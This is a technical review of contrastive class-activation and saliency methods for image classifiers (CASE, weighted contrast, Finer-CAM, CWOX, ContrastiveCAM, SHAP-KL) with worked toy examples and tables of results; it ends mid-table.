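The main empirical objection to single-class maps is that maps for different classes often look alike. Wang and Wang observed this in Grad-CAM's maps for the two most probable classes. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) test for it in *CASE*. For each image, they compute a map for each of the two most probable classes, keep the top 5% of pixels in each map, and measure what share of those pixels the two maps have in common. A method passes if its median overlap is statistically significantly below 50% in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

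Williamson and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and four related methods on four convolutional networks. For each network and dataset, they drew 1,000 validation images and kept those that the network classified correctly. DenseNet appears twice in the ImageNet results below because they repeated the test with maps from a different layer.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, last normalisation | ResNet | VGG |
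|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The five existing methods fail in 10 of 20 cases when the last convolution is used for DenseNet, and in 14 when the normalisation layer is used instead. The second count is probably fairer, because the last convolution in this version of DenseNet produces only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the final classification step, while the normalisation layer contains all of them.

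Williamson and colleagues describe the maps for different labels as nearly identical, but their test does not establish that. It compares only the top 5% of pixels in each map. Two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their pixels, so an overlap of 50% is large, but half of the selected pixels still differ. For ResNet, the paper describes the overlaps as often centred near or above 50%. It gives p-values and histograms but does not report for how many images the maps were almost the same. The test also ignores the rest of each map. ResNet's final feature maps are only 7 by 7 cells for a standard ImageNet picture, so the top 5% of pixels cover the area of about two and a half cells. Two maps can peak in the same place and differ everywhere else, as the hare and rabbit maps do.

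### How CASE removes shared evidence

Williamson and colleagues' own method, CASE, starts like Grad-CAM, with the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the feature maps. It then looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with this one on a validation set, and averages their gradients. If γ is the gradient for the class and γ̄ is the average for its rivals, CASE keeps

γ⊥ = γ − (γ·γ̄ / γ̄·γ̄) γ̄

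which is the part of γ at right angles to γ̄. This remainder supplies the weights for the feature maps, and CASE sets negative values in the finished map to zero.

One can imitate the procedure in the three-patch example by treating each patch as a feature map and using one rival class. Before the final step, the hare map becomes 0.28 for the body, 0.94 for the ears and −0.44 for the face. The rabbit map becomes 0.43, −0.80 and 0.44. The top patch is now the ears for the hare and, very narrowly, the face for the rabbit, so the two classes no longer share a top patch. But the body keeps a positive score in both maps, although it does nothing to separate the classes, because the procedure removes a shared direction rather than subtracting one logit from the other.

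CASE can also choose the wrong rivals for an image, because it picks them from the network's overall mistakes rather than from the image's own probabilities. If the network usually confuses hares with rabbits but splits its probability between hare and kangaroo for one photograph, CASE still removes what hares share with rabbits. Using one, three, five or ten rivals made little difference to the results.

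A method that removes what a class shares with its usual rivals is bound to do well on a test of overlap, so Williamson and colleagues also checked whether the regions CASE highlights affect the network's prediction. They removed the top 5% of pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. CASE and Grad-CAM were statistically indistinguishable on all four networks. On ConvNeXt, for example, their average falls were 0.205 and 0.192. On VGG, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) did significantly better than CASE (0.132). According to the paper's text, Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but the table shows a smaller fall for it (0.102).

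Williamson and colleagues explain the VGG results by suggesting that removing evidence shared by several classes can reduce confidence more than removing distinctive evidence. They accept that a non-contrastive method may be preferable for finding the regions that most affect confidence, and recommend CASE for distinguishing one plausible class from another. They did not compare CASE with other contrastive methods.

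### When two maps should look alike

Defenders of single-class maps can reply that maps for two classes should look alike when the same evidence supports both. Williamson and colleagues partly agree, writing that maps for an aeroplane and a barbell should differ more than maps for a terrier and a poodle. But their test applies the same 50% threshold to every pair, and the runner-up class is often similar to the top class.

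The clearest example comes from Zintgraf and colleagues, who used a photograph of an elephant for which the network's three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. The three logit maps looked similar, which they attributed to the characteristics that the animals share. When they used the output probabilities instead, the maps differed, and the ears turned out to be the crucial difference. The network, the photograph and the way of replacing patches were the same in both cases, so the similarity of the logit maps need not mean that the method was insensitive to the class.

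Similar maps for two classes can even be useful. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) describes a small network that identifies tree species from photographs of bark. When it made a mistake, the maps for the true and predicted species highlighted the same patch of bark. The paper concludes that the network was using the right part of the image but could not tell the species apart, and recommends finer resolution. Over its 88 errors, the network gave the wrong species an average probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.20. A contrastive map might have shown which details of the bark led to the errors, but it would have been less suited to showing that the scores for both species depended on the same patch.

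But shared evidence cannot explain all of the overlap. When Williamson and colleagues inspected a different layer of DenseNet, four methods went from passing to failing, although the network and its predictions stayed the same. The evidence the network uses in a photograph does not depend on which layer a researcher inspects, so overlap is at best a rough measure of shared evidence.

Comparing the predicted class with an unrelated one helps narrow down the cause, because unrelated classes should share less evidence. Arrighi and colleagues compared Grad-CAM's map for the predicted class with its map for another class chosen at random. They measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. For networks with standard training, the average was 0.003 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.20 on the 50 ImageNet classes. Grad-CAM evidently responds to the choice of class, even on a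 ResNet-50, the network on which it failed Williamson and colleagues' test. But some of the difference between the maps may come from blank ones. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so a class with no evidence in its favour can get a blank map, which has low similarity to almost any other map.

A more direct check is to remove the region that two maps share and record both logits. Greying out the body in the three-patch example lowers the hare and rabbit logits by 1.5 each, so both maps correctly rank it first. If only the hare logit had fallen, the rabbit map would be wrong. Williamson and colleagues' removal experiment recorded only the predicted class's probability, which cannot distinguish these two cases. The same check would resolve Score-CAM's dog and cat example. If covering the dog lowers the cat logit, the map that highlighted both animals was correct about the logit.

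## Contrasting the predicted class with its rivals

Removing a patch and recording the logits of two classes shows whether both depend on it, but this has to be repeated for every patch. It is quicker to compute a map for each class and subtract one from the other, which cancels anything that raises both logits equally. When there are more than two classes, the methods in this family differ mainly in how they weight each rival.

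### Mean, max and weighted contrast

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the logit of one class and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed, until every pixel has a share. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that on three well-known networks, the LRP maps for the three most probable classes were almost identical, and even a map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred looked the same. They argue that the image, not the class being explained, determines which neurons receive a share. A neuron with an output of zero gets none, and a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of several values, passes the score back only to the neuron that supplied that value. The same pixels therefore receive a share whichever class is explained.

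Their remedy is to compute a second map, for "not this class". To explain a zebra prediction, they spread the zebra score evenly over all the other classes and propagate it back to the pixels. They then subtract this map from the zebra map and set negative differences to zero. LRP preserves the total score, so both maps have the same sum and differ only in how they distribute it across the pixels.

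Wang and Wang call this approach mean contrast, and compare it with two others. Write φ_t for the map of class t and c for the number of classes. The three contrasts are

mean: φ_t − (1/(c − 1)) Σ φ_s

max: φ_t − φ_r, where r is the rival with the highest logit

weighted: φ_t − Σ α_s φ_s, where α_s = exp(z_s) / Σ exp(z_k)

All the sums exclude class t. The weights α_s are a softmax over the rival classes only, so α_s equals p_s / (1 − p_t), which is class s's share of the probability not assigned to t.

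In the three-patch example, the rabbit's weight in the map for hare is 0.818 and the fox's is 0.182. The body's value therefore falls from 1.5 to about 0.27 (1.5 − 0.818 × 1.5).

| | Body | Ears | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare, logit map | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Hare, mean contrast | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| Hare, max contrast | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Hare, weighted contrast | 0.274 | 0.945 | −0.445 |
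| Rabbit, max contrast | 0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Rabbit, weighted contrast | 0.179 | −0.917 | 0.476 |

All three contrasts give the ears the highest score for the hare. Max contrast gives the exact answer to "why hare rather than rabbit?", while weighted contrast also gives the body a small positive score because the body separates the hare from the fox.

Mean contrast is less useful in practice than it looks here. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found its maps almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM maps. They point out that the positive and negative scores of the 199 rivals largely cancel out. Training makes this cancellation nearly exact. At each step, the last layer's weights for a class change in proportion to the gap between the class's probability and its target. The probabilities and the targets both sum to one, so the gaps sum to zero, and plain gradient descent never changes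 the sum of the classes' weights. That sum starts near zero, and weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) pulls it closer. If the sum is exactly zero and the maps are linear in these weights, as Grad-CAM's are on the last feature maps, the average of the rivals' maps is −φ_t / (c − 1). Mean contrast then multiplies the original map by c / (c − 1), which is about 1.001 for a thousand classes. In the invented classifier, the weights for the body sum to 3.0, so mean contrast alters the map there.

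Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, measured how much Grad-CAM maps change when a summary of the rivals' logits is subtracted from the class's logit. They used four networks and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, scaled every map to run from 0 to 1, and took the mean squared difference from ordinary Grad-CAM. The difference was below 0.001 on every network when they subtracted the mean of the rivals' logits, and between 0.031 and 0.094 when they subtracted the highest. They count the close match in favour of the mean, because it makes their method a safe replacement for Grad-CAM, but it is a reason to avoid the mean when the aim is to see what separates two classes.

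Max contrast has a different weakness when a user asks for maps of the two most probable classes. Each is the other's top rival, so one map is the negative of the other and no third class has any influence. Wang and Wang show a photograph for which a network gave groove-billed ani a probability of 0.484, fish crow 0.251 and shiny cowbird 0.182. The bird's head is evidence for both the ani and the cowbird, but more for the cowbird. Max contrast doesn't show this because it subtracts only the fish crow's map from the ani's. Weighted contrast gives the cowbird about a third of the weight, so its maps show that the head favors the cowbird.

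### Why one backward pass is enough

Computing a thousand maps to subtract 999 of them would be slow, but weighted contrast does not require it. Softmax has a simple derivative. When the logit of class s rises slightly, the probability of class t changes at the rate

∂p_t/∂z_s = p_t (1[s = t] − p_s)

where 1[s = t] is 1 if s and t are the same class and 0 otherwise. Raising t's own logit therefore raises p_t at the rate p_t(1 − p_t), and raising a rival's logit lowers it at the rate p_t p_s. To find the effect of a pixel x, one multiplies each of these rates by the rate at which x changes that logit, and adds up the products:

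∂p_t/∂x = p_t(1 − p_t) ∂z_t/∂x − Σ p_t p_s ∂z_s/∂x

Taking p_t(1 − p_t) outside a bracket gives

∂p_t/∂x = p_t(1 − p_t) [ ∂z_t/∂x − Σ (p_s / (1 − p_t)) ∂z_s/∂x ]

The bracket is the weighted contrast of the gradient maps. The factor in front is the same for every pixel, so it changes the size of the numbers but not the pattern. For the hare it is 0.574 × 0.426, or 0.245, and the gradient of the hare probability is 0.067 for the body, 0.231 for the ears and −0.109 for the face. Dividing by 0.245 gives the weighted row of the table again. (The factor almost vanishes under saturation, when p_t is near zero or one.)

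A programmer can therefore get weighted contrast by running the usual backward pass from the softmax probability instead of the logit. This also works for Grad-CAM if one leaves out the last step, which sets negative values to zero, because averaging gradients and summing feature maps are both linear. Eriksson and colleagues remark that researchers had often computed gradients from the probability before, and that the original Grad-CAM paper mentions the option. They see Wang and Wang's contribution as showing what the result means.

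The same algebra connects weighted contrast to the log-odds in CLIMAX. The log-odds of t against all other classes are z_t − log Σ exp(z_s), whose gradient is the weighted contrast with no factor in front. One of Piland and colleagues' summaries of the rivals, the log-sum-exp, gives the same expression apart from a constant, so it also produces weighted contrast. On ImageNet, the log-sum-exp maps differed from ordinary Grad-CAM maps by 0.006 to 0.085.

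Weighted contrast uses the information of all classes, as Wang and Wang say, in the sense that every rival's gradient enters the sum. But as with L-CLIMAX, one can compute it from p_t alone, so it is both a single-class explanation of the probability and a contrastive explanation against "the rest". The map doesn't show that the body's score of 0.274 comes entirely from the fox.

The proportionality holds only at a single point. Wang and Wang extend it to integrated gradients, arguing that these equal the gradient multiplied by the input in networks without bias terms. That is true of the logits, which double when the input doubles, but not of the probabilities. In the three-patch example, integrating the gradient of the hare probability from a grey image to the real one gives 0.119 for the body, 0.220 for the ears and −0.098 for the face. The body's score is more than half the ears' score,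 compared with less than a third in the weighted contrast. This is because the fox is still a serious rival near the grey image, and the body is the patch that rules it out.

### The blurring experiment

Wang and Wang tested weighted contrast on five fine-grained datasets, whose classes are bird species, flower species, aircraft models, car models or dishes. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on each dataset and used only images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the two most probable classes, they made one Grad-CAM map from the logit and one with weighted contrast, keeping the negative values in both. They then blurred everything outside either the positive regions or the negative ones.

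The measure was the class's relative probability, which is its probability divided by the summed probabilities of the two leading classes. If a map identifies what separates the classes, keeping only the positive regions should raise this number and keeping only the negative regions should lower it. These are the averages for the second class.

| Dataset | Unaltered | Positive regions kept, logit | Positive regions kept, weighted | Negative regions kept, logit | Negative regions kept, weighted |
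|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

The most striking result is for the bird images. With logit maps, keeping only the regions scored as evidence for the second class raised its relative probability to 0.406, while keeping only those scored as evidence against it raised it slightly more, to 0.418. The sign of a logit score evidently did not predict which of the two species a region favoured. Both values moved towards 0.5, as expected if blurring merely removed information about the species. With weighted maps, keeping the positive regions made the second class clearly the more probable of the two, and keeping the negative regions reduced its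 relative probability to nearly zero. Results were similar when the hidden regions were filled with black or the average colour instead of blurred.

For one photograph, the network gave northern fulmar a probability of 0.731 and black-footed albatross, another seabird, 0.221. The logit map for each species covered most of the bird. Blurring the regions that counted against the albatross in its logit map reduced the albatross's probability to below 0.05, while blurring the negative regions of the weighted map raised it to 0.835.

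The relative probability of the most probable class had less room to rise. On the bird dataset, it rose from 0.710 to 0.752 with logit maps and to 0.845 with weighted maps.

### The reproduction

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring experiment on the birds with their own code. The second class's relative probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with logit maps and to 0.759 with weighted ones. They blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so the difference can't be due to the size of the maps' positive regions. Weighted maps also did better with XGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, reaching 0.785 compared with 0.504 for logit maps.

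The original paper came without working code, and the reproduction uncovered several errors and omissions. The most serious concerned a second experiment, which changed every pixel slightly in the direction of its score's sign and recorded the effect on the network. The published formula was meant to keep each pixel within a small distance ε of its original value, but it swapped the minimum and maximum, so it would have allowed a pixel to take any value from black to white. The paper also gave ε as 0.001, but Wang and Wang told Eriksson and colleagues they had used 0.003. With the corrected formula, the main result held. Following the weighted or max contrast raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy, while following the logit map or mean contrast mostly raised the logit.

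The appearance of the maps reproduced less well. Wang and Wang wrote that non-contrastive maps have much larger positive areas than negative ones, but in the reproduction, the negative areas of the logit maps were larger in every image shown. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper does not describe its procedure in enough detail to check. A third method, FullGrad, produced maps that were negative everywhere when it started from the probability, so Eriksson and colleagues had to rescale the values before any contrast appeared.

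Eriksson and colleagues also note that both experiments judge maps by their effect on probabilities, so a map computed from a probability is bound to do well. Agreement between the two teams therefore confirms the numbers but doesn't show whether the test is fair.

They then tried a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and lets each patch exchange information with all the others. Grad-CAM's maps were mostly meaningless, with or without the contrast, and the good examples they show are hand-picked. Attention rollout, which traces how information flows between patches through all the layers, did better. On a plate for which pad thai and rice were both candidate labels, it highlighted the noodles for the first label and the rice for the second. The contrastive version added detail when two classes were close in probability, but it looked much like the ordinary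 version when one class dominated and several others had about 0.05 each.

Grad-CAM's failure here may be weak evidence about contrasting classes. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a transformer has no single counterpart to the feature maps Grad-CAM was designed for, so researchers choose among several internal quantities, and the choice changes what the heat map means.

### When one class dominates

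The blurring experiment left out images for which the network was confident. Eriksson and colleagues reversed the selection, using only bird images whose second class had a probability below 0.1. The top class's probability now averaged 0.985. Keeping its positive regions gave 0.981 with logit maps and 0.979 with weighted ones, so the advantage on positive regions disappeared. A smaller advantage remained on negative regions, at 0.442 against 0.351.

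The first pair of numbers is hard to interpret because a probability of 0.985 can hardly rise, so any map that kept enough of the bird would have scored about the same. But Eriksson and colleagues also saw no difference between the two kinds of map on such images, and they give two reasons. First, when the second class is hardly more probable than the third or the tenth, the weights spread over many rivals whose maps cancel out. Weighted contrast is then close to mean contrast, which barely changes the map. Second, they found on ImageNet that gradients are larger for classes with higher logits, by a factor of three or four for a dominant class, so the rivals' maps are too faint to change the result much.

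This limits weighted contrast to images for which the leading classes have similar probabilities. Eriksson and colleagues argue that contrast is still useful when a network is confident, because it can be wrong, and a developer will then want to know why it scored the wrong class above the correct one. To investigate this, the developer can choose the correct class as the foil and subtract only that class's map.

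### Finer-CAM: choosing similar classes

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, also let the user choose the rival, and add a control for how strongly to subtract it. They compute Grad-CAM from

z_t − γ z_d

where d is a class similar to t. With γ at 0 this is ordinary Grad-CAM, and with γ at 1 it is the margin of t over d. By default they set γ to 0.6 and average the results for three similar classes. Comparing the hare with only the rabbit at this setting gives 0.6 for the body, 0.88 for the ears and −0.38 for the face. The ears come first, but the body is still visible, which avoids the impression that the classifier ignores it.

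The choice of rival changes the map, much as Lipton's account of contrastive explanation would predict. For a photograph of an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the yellow neck and chest. But the three most similar species have yellow parts too. Comparing the siskin with each of them in turn highlights the wing, the head and the back.

Zhang and colleagues subtract before setting negative values to zero, and they show that subtracting two finished maps gives noisy results. In the three-patch example, setting negative scores to zero first gives a hare map of 1.5, 0.7 and 0 and a rabbit map of 1.5, 0 and 0.3. Their difference is 0 for the body, 0.7 for the ears and −0.3 for the face, but the correct margin scores are 0, 1.0 and −0.5. The difference omits how much the ears lower the rabbit logit and how much the face lowers the hare logit.

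To evaluate the maps, they masked the top 5% or 10% of pixels and measured how much further the predicted class's probability fell than that of the most similar class. Adding the comparison increased this relative drop in 59 of 60 cases, which covered both masking levels, five fine-grained datasets, three base methods and two image encoders. The increase was usually modest. For Grad-CAM on a dataset of 525 bird species, the relative drop rose from 0.174 to 0.192. The standard deletion test, which tracks only the predicted class, showed almost no difference (0.079 and 0.076, where lower is better). The relative drop measures the same contrast between classes that the method builds into its maps, so the consistency of the gain is more informative than the fact that there was one.

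These tests used a vision transformer as the default encoder, so Grad-CAM can work on transformers with some choices of layer and training, even though Eriksson and colleagues had trouble with it.

Finer-CAM also seems to contradict Wang and Wang's conclusion that logit maps locate objects better, but its test does not measure whether a map covers the object. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of each map's total score that fell inside a box drawn around the object. On the CUB-200 birds, the comparison raised this share from 0.582 to 0.629. A map that marks only the wing tip can get a perfect score, because a map scores well if it keeps the background dark. Subtraction helps with this when similar birds appear on similar beaches. Someone who wants the whole bird outlined may still be better off with a small γ.

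Finer-CAM's subtraction makes little difference when no other class closely resembles the target class. Finer-CAM also doesn't fix a problem with ordinary Grad-CAM, which often highlights large areas away from the object when the classifier's prediction is wrong.

### CWOX: explaining all the leading classes

All the methods so far explain one class at a time, using its rivals only for comparison. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX), a method meant to explain every class that has a substantial probability.

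Their main example is a photograph containing several musical instruments. The network gives cello a probability of 0.839, acoustic guitar 0.081, banjo 0.036, violin 0.021 and electric guitar 0.008. Weighted contrast for the cello would give half the weight to the acoustic guitar and only 13% to the violin. But the guitar is a different object in another part of the picture, so a map of cello against guitar mostly shows where the cello is. It tells the reader little about whether the instrument might be a violin.

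Xie and colleagues therefore sort the leading classes into groups of rival labels for the same object. They run the network on its training images and record the few most probable labels for each image to find out which labels it confuses. They then treat each list as a short document and each label as a word, and use a text analysis method called hierarchical latent tree analysis to group labels that often occur together. This produces a tree with closely related labels on neighbouring branches. For one widely used network, the tree groups hare with wood rabbit, and banjo with acoustic and electric guitar. It also groups screwdriver with syringe, which look alike but are far apart in a dictionary's classification of objects.

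They build the tree once. To explain an image, CWOX then

1. takes the leading classes, for example the top five or as many as it takes to reach a total probability of 0.95;
2. divides them into clusters by cutting the tree just above the individual labels;
3. makes a map for each cluster, subtracts the map for all the other clusters together, and sets negative values to zero;
4. makes a map for each class within a cluster, subtracts the map for the cluster's other classes, sets negative values to zero, and keeps only the region that step 3 highlighted.

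Steps 3 and 4 require a score for each cluster. A cluster's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, and its logit is log Σ exp(z_s) over its members. Any method that makes a map for one class can then make one for a cluster. But if that method has already removed negative values, CWOX subtracts finished maps, which causes the loss that Zhang and colleagues describe.

For the instruments, the first stage separates cello and violin from the three guitar-like labels and locates each cluster in its own part of the photograph. Between cello and violin, the bottom of the instrument's body supports cello and the middle of the strings supports violin. Xie and colleagues find this plausible because cellos have large bodies, while the strings of the two instruments look much the same. The two-stage method did better than contrasting each class with all the others at once, both on their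 own measures and in a user study.

The two stages suit the three-patch classifier well. Hare and rabbit form one cluster and fox the other. The first map, scored by the gradient of the cluster's logit, gives the body 1.5 and the ears 0.32, so it mainly shows what rules out the fox. The second map, for hare against rabbit, highlights only the ears. Neither the logit map nor the weighted contrast separates the evidence against fox from the evidence against rabbit.

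The example also shows a drawback, because CWOX discards the face, which is the only evidence for rabbit. The face supports rabbit over hare by 0.5, but its score for the cluster as a whole is −0.011. Step 3 sets this score to zero, and step 4 then removes the face from every map within the cluster, leaving the rabbit map blank. Real maps have far more regions, so a blank one is less likely, but CWOX will always omit evidence that helps one class in a cluster while slightly lowering the cluster's total.

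The clusters do not always match objects either. Computer mouse and keyboard share a cluster because photographs often show both. Xie and colleagues accept this and treat the pair as one composite object, and the second stage can still tell the mouse from the keyboard. CWOX, like Williamson and colleagues' CASE, relies on a record of the network's behaviour over many images. But CWOX compares only classes that are probable for the image being explained, so it avoids CASE's risk of choosing the wrong rivals.

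### ContrastiveCAMs and maps for every pair

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of heat-map methods, describes the field as moving from explanations of one class score towards comparative and probabilistic ones. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) takes this furthest by keeping a separate map for every pair of classes.

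They start from HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first. For a network whose last layer is linear and has no bias term, the cells of the map for a class add up to exactly that class's logit, which is not true of Grad-CAM in general. If A_k is the map for class k, the ContrastiveCAM for k against k′ is

C(k, k′) = A_k − A_k′

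and its cells add up to the margin of k over k′. The whole set of maps for k then determines the probability of k:

p_k = 1 / Σ exp(−[sum of the cells of C(k, k′)])

where the outer sum runs over all classes k′, including k itself. For the hare, the margins are 0 over itself, 0.5 over the rabbit and 2.0 over the fox, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.5 + e^−2.0) is 0.574, as it should be. A single logit map cannot give this number.

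Setpal and Liu add that a cell with a score of zero in all of these maps has no influence on the prediction. This is true of cells in the last feature maps, but each of those cells can draw on a large part of the photograph, so the patch of image beneath a zero-scoring cell may still affect the prediction.

With a thousand classes, there are 999 maps, too many for a person to look through. Setpal and Liu also define an average of them, but it equals mean contrast up to a constant factor, and for most trained networks it should look almost the same as the HiResCAM of a single logit. The pairwise maps are more useful for training than for viewing. Setpal and Liu train with a penalty on any contrast, positive or negative, that comes from the background. This requires outlines of the objects in the training images, though rough ones from a segmentation program are enough.

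On a dataset of water birds and land birds, standard training gave 98.7% accuracy in the usual habitats and 41.7% when the backgrounds were swapped. Training with the penalty gave 94.4% and 73.3%. But Setpal and Liu point out that HiResCAM and ContrastiveCAM coincide on this dataset because it has only two classes, so the choice between them cannot explain the largest improvement. On ImageNet photographs, where the two maps differ, the penalty raised accuracy from 74.8% to 75.8% with replaced backgrounds and lowered it from 82.9% to 81.9% with the original ones. Two earlier methods that guide training with other kinds of maps did not improve on standard training on the replaced backgrounds (73.8% and 74.8%). Setpal and Liu suspect that the maps were the reason, but these methods also use different penalties, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of contrast.

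Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, take the opposite approach. They copy the network's last layer and train the copy to make an independent yes-or-no decision for each class. They draw the maps from the copy, while the original layer still makes the predictions. Each class's score is then meaningful without reference to its rivals. But because the copy is trained separately, the features that raise its score for hare may differ from those that led the original layer to choose hare.

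A contrastive map can also keep the shared evidence that defenders of single-class maps want to see. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) explain the margin between two classes by concepts instead of pixels in *Contrastive Concept Importance*. They split the activity of a late layer into ten recurring visual patterns for each class and use integrated gradients to divide the margin among them. They then report each pattern's effect on the two logits separately. In the three-patch example, this would give the body patch 1.5 for the hare and 1.5 for the rabbit, where a map of the margin shows only a zero.

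The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Several patterns strongly raised the logits for both breeds, so their effects partly cancelled out in the comparison. One of the ten beagle patterns favoured the foxhound, which an ordinary ranking of the patterns' importance for beagles does not reveal. More of these patterns favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network less often mistakes for a beagle.

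Visser and colleagues tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes. Removing the two highest-ranked patterns from the network's activity changed the margin more than removing two at random. The advantage over a ranking by ordinary importance was clearest for patterns that favour the rival class. They advise relying on the order and sign of the scores more than on their exact size, because ten patterns reproduce the layer's activity only approximately.

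## One explanation for the whole class distribution

Finer-CAM, CWOX and the other contrastive methods all start from one or more classes picked by a person or a program. Jethani and colleagues think that picking a class can mislead. A map for one class gives its highest scores to the regions that support that class. A reader who looks only at those regions misses the evidence for other classes, and the class can look more likely than it does on the full image. They propose scoring regions by how well they preserve the whole class-probability vector, which gives a single map and requires no choice of class.

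### How a map can exaggerate a class

In the main example, a model reads a hospital discharge summary and gives the patient a 55% chance of readmission. The summary includes the words "pt denies chest pain", where "pt" means patient. A map for the class "readmitted" gives "denies" a low score because the word makes readmission less likely. A reader who sees only the high-scoring words sees "chest pain" without the denial, and may think the chance of readmission is 80%. Both percentages are illustrative.

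The three-patch classifier has the same weakness. It gives the hare a probability of 0.574, and the face is the only patch that lowers this probability. Greying out the face while keeping the body and ears raises it to 0.676.

Jethani and colleagues call the effect label leakage when the class being explained is the correct one, and they prove three lemmas about it. The first is that a map made for the true label can select features that predict this label better, on average, than the full input does. The proof uses two features, a random number between 0 and 1 and a constant of one half, and the label is 1 with a probability equal to their mean. The explanation shows the random number when it favours the true label and the constant when it does not. If the random number is 0.2 and the label is 1, the full input gives the label a probability of 0.35, but the constant alone gives 0.5. The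 selected feature gives the true label a higher probability than the full input does in 37.5% of cases, and the same probability in the rest.

The second lemma rules this out for any explanation computed from the input alone, because selecting features is processing the input, and processing cannot add information about the label.

The third lemma concerns the usual practice of explaining the predicted class. The prediction depends only on the input, so by the second lemma the true label does not leak on average. But the explanation can still make the predicted class look too likely on particular inputs. The proof uses an example with two yes-or-no features and three classes. The first class has a probability of 1 when the first feature is present and the second absent, and 0.5 otherwise, so it is always the prediction. The explanation shows only the first feature when that feature is present,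 and only the second when the first is absent. The class then appears to have a probability of 0.75 when both features are present and 0.9 when both are absent, although its true probability is 0.5 in both cases. Averaged over all inputs, its apparent probability is 0.74 instead of 0.70.

The first and third lemmas show only that some explanation and some data behave this way, and the proofs use explanations constructed for the purpose. Experiments are needed to tell whether LIME or Grad-CAM does the same. Jethani and colleagues used seven single-class methods to make maps for the true label on three clinical datasets, then gave a classifier only the top-ranked features. On all three datasets, for many of the methods, the classifier gave the true label a higher average log-probability from part of the input than from all of it. Two runs of their own methods also slightly exceeded the full-input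 result, which is impossible in theory by the second lemma, so they took that excess as a measure of the classifier's estimation error. The excess for the single-class methods was larger. This is good evidence of leakage, but only for maps made with knowledge of the correct label.

### Preserving every probability

Jethani and colleagues call a method distribution-aware if it takes no class as input and prefers explanations that keep the class probabilities close to those for the full image. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two class-probability vectors p and q it is

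KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c)

where the sum runs over all classes c. It is zero when the vectors are equal and positive otherwise. Their method SHAP-KL values a set s of visible regions by

v(s) = −KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x_s) )

where p(y|x) is the class-probability vector for the full image and p(y|x_s) is the vector when only the regions in s are visible. The best possible value is zero. SHAP-KL then uses v as the payoff in the usual Shapley calculation, so a region's score is the average amount by which revealing it brings the probabilities closer to their final values.

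A classifier trained on whole images may respond erratically to images with large parts missing. Jethani and colleagues therefore train a second network, which they call a surrogate, on randomly masked images to estimate the class probabilities from whatever is visible. Unlike LIME's surrogate, it is a full-sized network, and the same one is used for every image. On whole retinal images it did about as well as the original classifier, with an area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well a classifier separates classes) of 0.951 against 0.947. Strictly speaking, SHAP-KL explains the surrogate, which may rely on different regions from the original even though the two perform similarly.

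Computing SHAP-KL for 2,500 retinal images took about 106 hours. A faster version, FastSHAP-KL, trains another network to produce the map directly. Training took about two days, and the network then produced maps for all 2,500 images in half a minute.

In the three-patch example, the value is −0.214 when every patch is grey. Revealing only the body raises it to −0.031, revealing only the ears raises it to −0.141, and revealing only the face lowers it to −0.279. Averaging over all orders of revealing the patches gives SHAP-KL scores of 0.149 for the body, 0.089 for the ears and −0.024 for the face. The body scores highest because it takes most of the probability away from the fox. Although the body best preserves the distribution, an image that shows only the body gives the two leading classes, hare and rabbit, the same probability of 0.450.

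### Results on clinical data

To compare maps, Jethani and colleagues reveal the top n% of regions and record the log-probability that the second network gives the true label. They average this over all test images and plot it against n to get an inclusion curve. The score, iAUC, is the area under this curve, averaged over n from 0 to 100, and scores closer to zero are better. Jethani and colleagues prove that, among maps made without the true label, a distribution-aware map gets the best possible score, so the test favors maps of this kind.

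The next table gives the scores when the single-class methods explain the predicted class. The first three methods are distribution-aware. REAL-X, from earlier work, trains a network to pick a small set of features that preserves the distribution. SHAP-S is SHAP computed with the second network, and FastSHAP is a fast version of SHAP-S. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

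| Method | Retinal images | ECGs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | −1.400 | −0.075 | −0.634 |
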